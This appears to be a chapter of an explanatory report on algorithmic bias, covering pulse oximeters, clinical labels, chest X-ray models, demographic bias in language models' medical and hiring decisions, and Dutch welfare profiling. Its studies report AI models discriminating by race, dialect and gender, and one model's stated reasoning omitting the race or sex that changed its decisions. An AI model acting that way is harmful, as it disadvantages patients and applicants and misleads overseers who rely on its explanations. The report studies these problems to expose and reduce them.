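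*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had lent to covid patients at home. Staff in 24 intensive care units took readings from 903 patients and compared them with arterial blood samples taken at the same time. They measured skin colour with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity instead. For the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the device.

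That small shift greatly changed who would have been told to get help. The health service told patients at home to seek medical advice if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices gave a falsely reassuring reading above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a patient's true level is 92%, and readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the average reading is 92.5%, about 16% of readings will exceed 94%. If the average is one point higher, about 37% will.

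False alarms, by contrast, were less common for patients with darker skin. The patients were critically ill and on ventilators, so the exact error rates may differ for people at home. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that earlier research had pooled readings from different brands, which could make a fault in some devices look like a fault in all. Martin and colleagues avoided this by analysing each model separately, and found higher readings on darker skin with all five.

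It is harder to establish how much harm the errors do. An analysis of five US databases, *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, found that patients whose low oxygen the device had missed were more likely to die in hospital, even after adjusting for age, sex and organ failure. But a later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too little evidence to conclude firmly whether the consequences differ by race.

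A model that uses oximeter readings as a feature will tend to underestimate how ill patients with dark skin are. A wrong reading, unlike a missing test, leaves no gap in the record to alert the developer. If the label is also based on the oximeter, for example "oxygen fell below 90%", checking the model's predictions against that label will not reveal the error. Adding race to the model would correct the error only roughly, because skin colour varies widely within racial groups.

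### What doctors write and decide

Doctors' notes record their impressions of patients. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, used software to search the notes of 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for words such as "noncompliant" and "resistant". At least one such description appeared in the notes of 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of white patients. The adjusted odds were 2.54 times as high for Black patients, according to a review by Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025), *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found a similar racial difference in maternity notes.

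Race may not be the only reason for such language. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and, in the US, mostly affects Black people. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos et al., 2026) reports that patients with the disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative description compared with other Black patients, but similar odds to patients with opioid use disorder. The researchers suggest that the stigma may have more to do with opioid use than with race.

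None of these studies tested whether a model trained on the notes treated patients differently. A description like "noncompliant" could distort a model's predictions because it is a weak proxy for race. About 80% of the Chicago patients with a negative description were Black, compared with 61% of all patients. The description may also reflect a doctor's irritation rather than the patient's behavior. But some patients do stop taking their medicine, and a model that ignored every such note would lose useful information.

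Doctors' decisions about treatment also become labels. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models on 376,211 emergency visits to the Boston hospital. Without race as a feature, the model identified 64.7% of the white patients whom doctors had admitted but only 53.5% of the Black patients, an equal opportunity gap of 11 points. Adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for white patients.

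The hospital had admitted 43% of white patients and 29% of Black patients, so a single cut-off could produce some of this gap even if every admission had been justified. But the labels record doctors' decisions, which may not match patients' need for a bed. In the matched Boston visits, doctors admitted 37.7% of white patients and 35.0% of Black patients with the same complaint and urgency. If some of those Black patients should have been admitted, the model learned to send similar patients home.

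### Missed disease in X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three US collections and measured how often each model classified a patient as healthy when the label listed a disease. In the collection that recorded race and insurance, this underdiagnosis was more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, and Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than white women.

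One collection showed a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. It came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and it had few healthy patients over 80.

The groups in which the models missed more disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were wrongly classifying patients in these groups as healthy, rather than making more errors of every kind. They suggested that the models were amplifying underdiagnosis by doctors.

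In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the experiment could not show this. One problem was that the groups differed in age and health. In one collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had a clear X-ray, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. With a single cut-off for everyone, a group with more healthy members can easily have more missed disease and fewer false alarms, even if the labels are correct.

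The test labels were also a problem because they came from the same source as the training labels. As in the earlier health service example, a model that copied the radiologists' omissions perfectly would have a measured underdiagnosis rate of zero, while one that found the overlooked patients would appear to raise false alarms.

A model that simply copied radiologists' omissions would therefore not produce the high underdiagnosis rates in the study, but less regular omissions could lead to them. If radiologists missed half the ill people in a group at random, the model might give all the ill people in that group lower scores, and some whose illness the radiologists had recorded would then fall below the cut-off. X-ray models can detect race, so they could learn to lower scores for one racial group. The published error rates can't distinguish this explanation from a difference in base rates.

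The software that extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports added further errors. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found significant bias in the "no finding" labels of the Boston collection and suggested that it might partly explain the gaps between age groups. Better software could reduce the extraction errors, but it could not correct mistakes that radiologists had made in the reports.

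Bernhardt and colleagues did not suggest the models were fair, and a hospital that used one with a single cut-off would still have reason to worry about the unequal error rates. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Developers can adjust for differences in age or disease rates, but if the diagnoses are faulty, experts have to relabel the images.

### Changing only the patient's identity

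Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same case several times and changing only who the patient is. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

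According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, nine AI models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when a patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They were more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which neither the medical details nor clinical guidelines justified.

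Since the medical details were the same, the identity labels must have caused the differences. An urgent referral could save a patient's life, but an unnecessary invasive procedure could cause injury, so more care can be better or worse. The experiment did not show how doctors would have used the advice. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the team planned to measure the effects in hospitals next.

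Other tests show that bias varies by model. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London and made a male and a female version of each. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the study's measures. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences of the four models tested. Its summaries focused more on physical and mental health problems for men and more often understated women's needs. A council relying on such summaries might offer a woman less help than a man with the same needs, though the study compared wording rather than decisions about care.

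The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. That share may be too high if researchers are less likely to publish null results like the one for Llama 3.

Newer work still finds bias. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models on emergency triage, the task of deciding how urgently each patient needs care. The models coped better than conventional machine learning with missing data and unfamiliar conditions, but showed biases related to sex and race. Developers replace models so quickly that these results may not hold for the latest ones. The newest models Rickman tested, for example, date from 2024. A hospital would need to repeat the test on the exact model it plans to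 use.

### Does a doctor's review correct the bias?

Hospitals usually present such models as advice that a doctor can reject. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, while the US Food and Drug Administration only recommends it. Oversight works only if doctors notice when the advice is wrong. Doctors using Impact Pro, the tool that used cost as a stand-in for illness, corrected only a small part of the disparity.

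For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge why patients in written cases had trouble breathing. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points.

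Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased models, not significantly less than without an explanation. The clinicians could have ignored the advice, but many evidently trusted it even when the highlighted areas had little to do with the disease.

Bad advice from an AI system can also affect people's decisions after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had volunteers classify images of invented tissue samples with help from a system that repeatedly made the same mistake. The volunteers tended to copy the mistake and kept making it after the researchers took the system away. The experiment shows that people can learn a system's errors, but it doesn't show that doctors learn prejudice this way, because the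 images had nothing to do with race or sex.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how people respond to biased advice. 438 clinicians and 516 other people read about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without advice, their choices did not differ by the man's race or religion. When a biased model more often recommended calling the police for Black or Muslim men, participants became more likely to call the police for those men. When the same model flagged a risk of violence instead of recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

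Advice from AI does not always widen gaps in care between groups of patients. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. Advice from the language model GPT-4 improved the doctors' decisions by similar amounts for both patients. The researchers had not made this advice biased, so the trial does not test whether doctors can resist biased advice. With only 50 doctors, it could also have missed a moderate difference between the patients.

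All these experiments used written, recorded or invented cases, and doctors may be more careful with a real patient. But the experiments also gave participants the correct facts about each case, whereas a doctor on a ward may see the same falsely high oxygen reading and irritable note as the model. A doctor who distrusts the reading can order an arterial blood test. But no doctor can tell from a single patient's record that the hospital takes fewer blood cultures from Black patients, because that pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of visits.

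## Do language models trained on human text discriminate?

Amazon's hiring tool learned from CVs the company had received. General-purpose language models are not trained on a single employer's records, yet nine of them gave different medical advice when researchers changed only the patient's identity. Hiring experiments have found similar effects, but many recent models favour women or Black applicants, which is hard to explain if the models only repeat old prejudices.

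### How associations enter from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The label for each example is the word that came next. Suppose the text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and 900 continue with "she" and 100 with "he". The best prediction gives "she" a probability of 0.9. None of these sentences records a decision about a nurse, and the 900 may all be accurate. But if a hospital later asks the model which of two applicants would make a better nurse, the same association could count in a woman's favour.

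Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, an older technology that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested embeddings made from web text in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017). The web text contained 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019).

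The team adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT), replacing reaction times with the similarity between the lists of numbers that represent words. Suppose flower names have an average similarity of 0.5 to pleasant words and 0.3 to unpleasant ones, and the reverse is true of insect names. Flowers score 0.2 and insects −0.2, a difference of 0.4. To test whether chance could explain this difference, researchers shuffle the flower and insect names between the two sets many times and check how often a difference that large appears.

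The embeddings reproduced a range of results that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as the preference for flowers over insects, while others concerned race and gender. The embeddings also reflected the actual proportions of men and women in different occupations. An association in text can therefore be a prejudice, an accurate statistic or a mixture of the two, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish them. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the score also mixes explicit and implicit bias, since people write down both.

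### Judging people by dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, and a translation of each into standard American English. One pair was "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used unrelated tweets in each dialect. They prompted the models to describe the writer and never mentioned race.

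Across 12 versions of five models, including GPT-4, the words most strongly linked to the dialect were negative, such as "lazy", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. This link was modest, accounting for about 19% of the variation in prestige between occupations.

The team then invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides a case this way, so the figures show an association but don't estimate its effect on real trials. Further tests suggested that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could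 not explain the results.

These models are now old, but the study is still useful because it compared their output when race was mentioned with their output when only the dialect revealed it.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions. They also use preference training, often based on people's choices between two answers to the same question.

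Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which, unlike GPT-3, was trained on human preferences. The table shows how favourable each model's five strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The associations with African Americans became much more positive, but those with the dialect hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers recognise open racism, so they filter it out and train against it, but they miss subtler prejudice. This is plausible because someone comparing two answers can reject a racial insult, but a salary estimate that is 2% too low looks reasonable until it is compared with thousands of others. Comparing a new model with its predecessor isn't a controlled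 experiment, though, since the two may differ in other ways.

Later training can also reduce a bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained favoured the group called "we" and disparaged others, but only some of the models with later training did.

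It is uncertain how far such improvements extend. Jessica (2024) argues in a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, that later training mainly affects a model's responses to the kinds of prompt it covers. A sufficiently different prompt can bring the old associations back. It would also be difficult to remove them all without losing harmless or accurate ones, such as the association between women and yoga.

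### Passing one test and failing another

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for bias in models that seemed to have none. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of ambiguous questions designed to invite stereotypes by responding that it lacked the information. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models an association test that did not measure reaction times. Each model received a list of words and had to write one of two group labels beside each word.

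In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. The score adds the share of one label's words that fit the stereotype to the same share for the other label, then subtracts one:

8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1

Random answers score zero on average. If each label had received six words that fit the stereotype and two that didn't, the score would have been 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5.

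In a second test, the models made decisions, such as writing short profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommending one as an executive and the other as a secretary. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. On average, the eight models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test. The decisions were less biased than the word lists, however, and were sometimes biased in the opposite direction, for example in favour of gay candidates. GPT-4 was also less biased when it gave a yes or no about one person than when it chose between two.

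The most striking race results may partly reflect associations with colours, because the bias was strongest for the words "black" and "white" and weaker for African names. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) suggests that later training leads models to treat "black" as a colour when the context is ambiguous, so the safeguards against racism have no effect. In its association task, a model paired "black" with negative words 64.1% of the time before later training and 91.4% afterwards, when chance would give 50%. With racially distinctive names in the prompt, the figure after later training was 38.5%. A test using only colour words is therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat a person with a typically Black name.

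### Do association tests predict decisions?

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of zero, it would be about 73% at a score of one.

However, the researchers designed each decision to resemble the matching word test and put both tasks in the same prompt. GPT-4 therefore generated its decision from text that already contained its word list, which could have strengthened the link between the two. The researchers acknowledge that the similarity between the tasks may limit how well the result applies to ordinary use.

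*Bias in Language Models* (2024) found no such link when the tasks were less alike. It compared seven models on three abstract tests of gender and occupation, and on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English. The least biased model on an abstract test was also the least biased on a realistic task only as often as a randomly chosen model would be.

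*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found that GPT-4o showed significant bias in only one of 12 cases when asked directly. When it controlled simulated characters from different social groups, the characters' actions differed significantly in 11 of the 12. Direct questions can therefore miss a stereotype. But the result doesn't establish how the model would screen CVs, because a model that writes stereotyped characters won't necessarily reject real applicants because of those stereotypes.

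Psychologists have had much the same argument about whether the IAT predicts people's behaviour. With a model, the simpler solution is to test the decision itself. An employer who wants to know whether a model screens CVs fairly can give it thousands of matched CVs at little cost.

### Matched CVs with different names

Most CV experiments give models the same test that economists give employers, using identical CVs with different names.

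In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert whole documents into lists of numbers. The models ranked 554 CVs by their similarity to each of 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Every applicant had one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

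White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men's names did worst, losing every test in some comparisons. These percentages measure how often a difference was significant, not how large it was. They also depend on how the researchers chose the names. White names in the main set appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as Black men's names, a ratio roughly in line with the US population. Matching the names' frequency in a different way could change which race the models favoured in most tests. Part of the apparent racial preference may therefore be a preference for common names, though that would still harm Black applicants if their names are rarer.

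Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, based on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. GPT-3.5, the oldest, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap was therefore

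(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favour of white names. A field experiment with 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

No newer model significantly favoured white names, and nine of the 13 significantly favoured Black ones. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five models. A plus sign means white applicants or men had the advantage.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
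|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.0 points, for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so they have little evidence about the earlier generation. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, which employers may leave on.

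### Realistic prompts and larger gaps

A model that seems fair in a simple test can behave differently when the prompt resembles an employer's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs and an instruction not to discriminate. Racial gaps were close to zero when the prompt included little else. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

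When the prompt included details about Meta, the racial gap in interview rates rose to between six and nine percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For one version of Mistral, it rose from two points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

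The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names from the CVs would not have been enough to prevent discrimination, because some models also favoured applicants who mentioned a historically Black college over those who mentioned a mainly white one.

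The experiment doesn't fully represent hiring, because its main tests of real CVs used only ones from information technology and most prompts had no detailed job description. A larger study by An and colleagues (2025), with about 361,000 CVs, found that a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Karvonen and Marks put the effects in that study at only 1% to 2%.

Results also depend on what the model has to produce. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that suggested different combinations of sex and ethnic group. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

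Some of that difference came from wording, because the male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the female ones used phrases such as "people manager". With identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent. The DeepSeek model in this experiment estimated higher salaries for men, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 invited more women to interview in the audit by Gao and colleagues. An employer can't assume that a model that favours women at one stage of hiring will also favour them at the next.

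Comparing two groups also does not show whether a model favours one or penalises the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included CVs with no name. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant lower with any name, whether Black, Hispanic or white, than with no name. Other models scored CVs with names higher.

### Do models simply mirror their data?

GPT-3.5 favoured white men, as one would expect if models only reproduced old hiring prejudices from web text, but the newer results don't fit that explanation. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as methods improved, back towards it. Pretraining could also produce a preference for Black applicants, because web text includes arguments against discrimination and descriptions of employers who want more diverse staff, so the direction of a gap doesn't show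 which stage of training caused it.

The prompt is another possible cause. Karvonen and Marks tested whether Meta's language about diversity had produced the preference for Black and female applicants by deleting that language. The preference remained about as large, which makes that explanation unlikely. The instruction against discrimination could still contribute, since every prompt contained one and the size of the gap varied with its wording. The wording of a job advertisement can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, average interest was lowest for Black characters of both sexes, at about 6.8 out of 10.

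To separate the causes, researchers would need to test the same model before and after later training, each time with and without the suspect part of the prompt. The invented result below is in percentage points, and a plus sign means an advantage for Black applicants.

| | Plain prompt | Prompt with company description |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | −2 | −2 |
| After later training | 0 | +8 |

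In this example, the company description makes no difference to the original model, and later training alone brings the gap only to zero, so the eight-point gap requires both the description and the later training. None of the CV experiments above made this full comparison. It is difficult partly because a model with only pretraining tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

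Tracing an effect to the pretraining text requires changing the text and training a second model on it. For example, researchers could swap men's and women's names throughout and see whether the gap reverses. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) developed a method for finding the sources of bias in embeddings, but retraining a large language model for each test would be extremely expensive.

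Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations. They found the pattern of activity that distinguished Black from white people in simple invented cases, then held it at the midpoint between the two groups while the model read real CVs, and did the same for sex. Gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race or sex contributed to the decisions, though it doesn't show whether pretraining or later training made them depend on it. Marks works for Anthropic, which develops one of the models in the study, but the team tested the edit on models from other companies.

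Models can also develop biases that were not in their training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly assign people from invented groups to jobs. According to SocialTalent's *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones*, the four groups differed only in name and had the same chance of success in every job. The models still sorted the groups into different jobs, and did so more strongly than people had in the original experiment.

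A feedback loop like the one that misdirects police patrols can cause this, but here the starting data contained no prejudice. If the first person from one group to try a job happens to succeed and the first from another group fails, that luck alone can influence the model's later choices.

### Do recruiters correct the model?

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review.

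*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people. Participants chose between white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated model whose racial bias the researchers controlled. With no advice or neutral advice, according to HCAMag, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the model moderately favoured either group, their choices shifted towards that group. When its bias was severe, they picked the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time.

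Participants' choices were balanced without advice, so the biased recommendations probably caused the change. But the participants weren't filling real vacancies, and recruiters who have to work with the people they choose might be more careful. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the process don't adequately deal with the problem.

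*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. It compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists were fairer to men and women than lists from automated matching alone. The more recruiters deliberated, the fairer their lists became. The two studies are compatible, since people may choose fairly when they search for themselves and still follow a biased ranking when they see one first. A reviewer with only a few seconds to approve a model's shortlist is closer to the second situation.

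## What happened when governments automated decisions about people?

A fault in a government's system is harder to escape than one in an employer's model. A rejected job applicant can apply to another employer, but someone who needs welfare, a student grant or release from jail usually has only one agency or court to turn to. Several European welfare agencies have used systems that flagged some groups far more often than others. The causes differed, and officials sometimes made the disparity worse.

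### The same mistake about the same people

Automation replaces many people's judgements with one rule, so the same number of mistakes can fall on fewer people. Suppose 100,000 good borrowers each apply to three banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10% of them.

| | Banks make unrelated mistakes | Banks share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Borrowers refused by at least one bank | 27,100 | 10,000 |
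| Borrowers refused by all three | 100 | 10,000 |

Banks that share a model wrongly refuse fewer people in total, but 10,000 of those people can't borrow anywhere. An auditor examining any one bank would find a 10% error rate either way.

This can be unfair even if the 10,000 have no protected trait in common. If one employer rejects applicants because of the font on their CVs, each applicant misses out on one job, and employers arguably have no duty to choose efficiently. If a whole industry uses a model with that quirk, the same applicants are shut out of a line of work for no good reason. Equal error rates between men and women, or between racial groups, would not help them.

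Systems don't have to be identical to fail the same people. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that training separate models on the same data reliably made this more likely. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so comparing group averages would miss part of it. For systems adapted from one large pretrained model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

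Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can also make employers' decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the method each employer used before. A strong candidate whom one employer underrates may still impress the next if they use separate methods, but not if they share a ranking.

Officials can in principle go against a system's advice, but Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that they may lack the time, context or skills to do so. They may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility for the result.

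### Nationality as an input

In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

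In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the system's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Somebody had decided that not having it was a reason for suspicion, so the scandal is not a clean example of neutral data producing discrimination. More accurate fraud records would not have removed the nationality input, and deleting it might still have left proxies for nationality in the system.

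Amsterdam and Leiden used a cruder tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors. It is also no longer used.

### Student grants and three neutral criteria

Some Dutch students receive a grant for living away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 180 to help find those who were really still at home. The score was based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. An official then went down the list for each region and chose whom to investigate. DUO did not use nationality or origin to make this selection.

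The score came from simple written rules, not a trained model, so biased training data can't explain the result. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared the scores and checks with national statistics office data on students' origins. Among 248,650 grant recipients in 2014, students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score. They were 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a home visit and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

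The rules assigned more risk to students in the lowest levels of vocational education and to those whose registered address was close to their parents. Both features are strongly associated with a non-European migration background, so they worked as proxies for it.

The officials' choices then widened the gap. They were 5.5 times as likely to select students with a non-European background as students of Dutch origin among those with high-risk scores, and 1.8 times as likely among those with low-risk scores. The table applies these ratios to two invented groups of 10,000 students.

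| | Dutch origin | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk students | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Selected from high-risk students | 2% = 20 | 11% = 220 |
| Low-risk students | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Selected from low-risk students | 0.2% = 18 | 0.36% = 29 |
| Selected in total | 38 | 249 |

The final ratio is 6.6, close to the 6.2 in the audit. If officials had selected 2% of high-risk and 0.2% of low-risk students from both groups, they would have chosen 56 students with a non-European background, 1.5 times as many as from the other group. Most of the disparity in this example therefore comes from how officials selected students.

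Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused the disparity. The working instructions alone may have caused it. For example, they excluded student houses from visits, and officials paid attention to whether a student was registered with relatives. If students from migrant families more often live with relatives, following such instructions would produce a disparity. But Algorithm Audit did not investigate how the officials' selection became so unequal.

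The figures also imply that visits to students with a non-European background found misuse more often, since these students had 6.2 times the selections but only 3.0 times the fruitless visits. That doesn't establish that they misused the grant more often, because DUO rarely checked students of Dutch origin and its random sample was too small to compare the true rates.

Most agencies cannot repeat this audit because they have no data on origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a tool that instead searches for clusters of people whom a system treats unusually. The clusters it found in DUO's records matched the groups that the first audit had identified as disadvantaged. However, the researchers could confirm the match only because the statistics office had data on origin, and they do not consider the tool a replacement for such data.

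An inquiry by the accountancy firm PwC found that DUO had checked students more often in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin, even though its criteria seemed neutral. The education minister reported this to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in March 2024. In later answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government accepted that type of education had too weak a statistical link with misuse to justify its use as a criterion. The trade publication Computable reports that the data protection authority also found the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful.

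DUO began repaying students in September 2025. In *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to parliament, the education minister accepted that the state is also liable for damages. The state will offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty. About 10,000 who had to pay a fine or return money can accept €2,000 plus interest or have their losses assessed individually. The government expects this compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who broke the rules, because the state assumes that DUO obtained its evidence unlawfully in every case.

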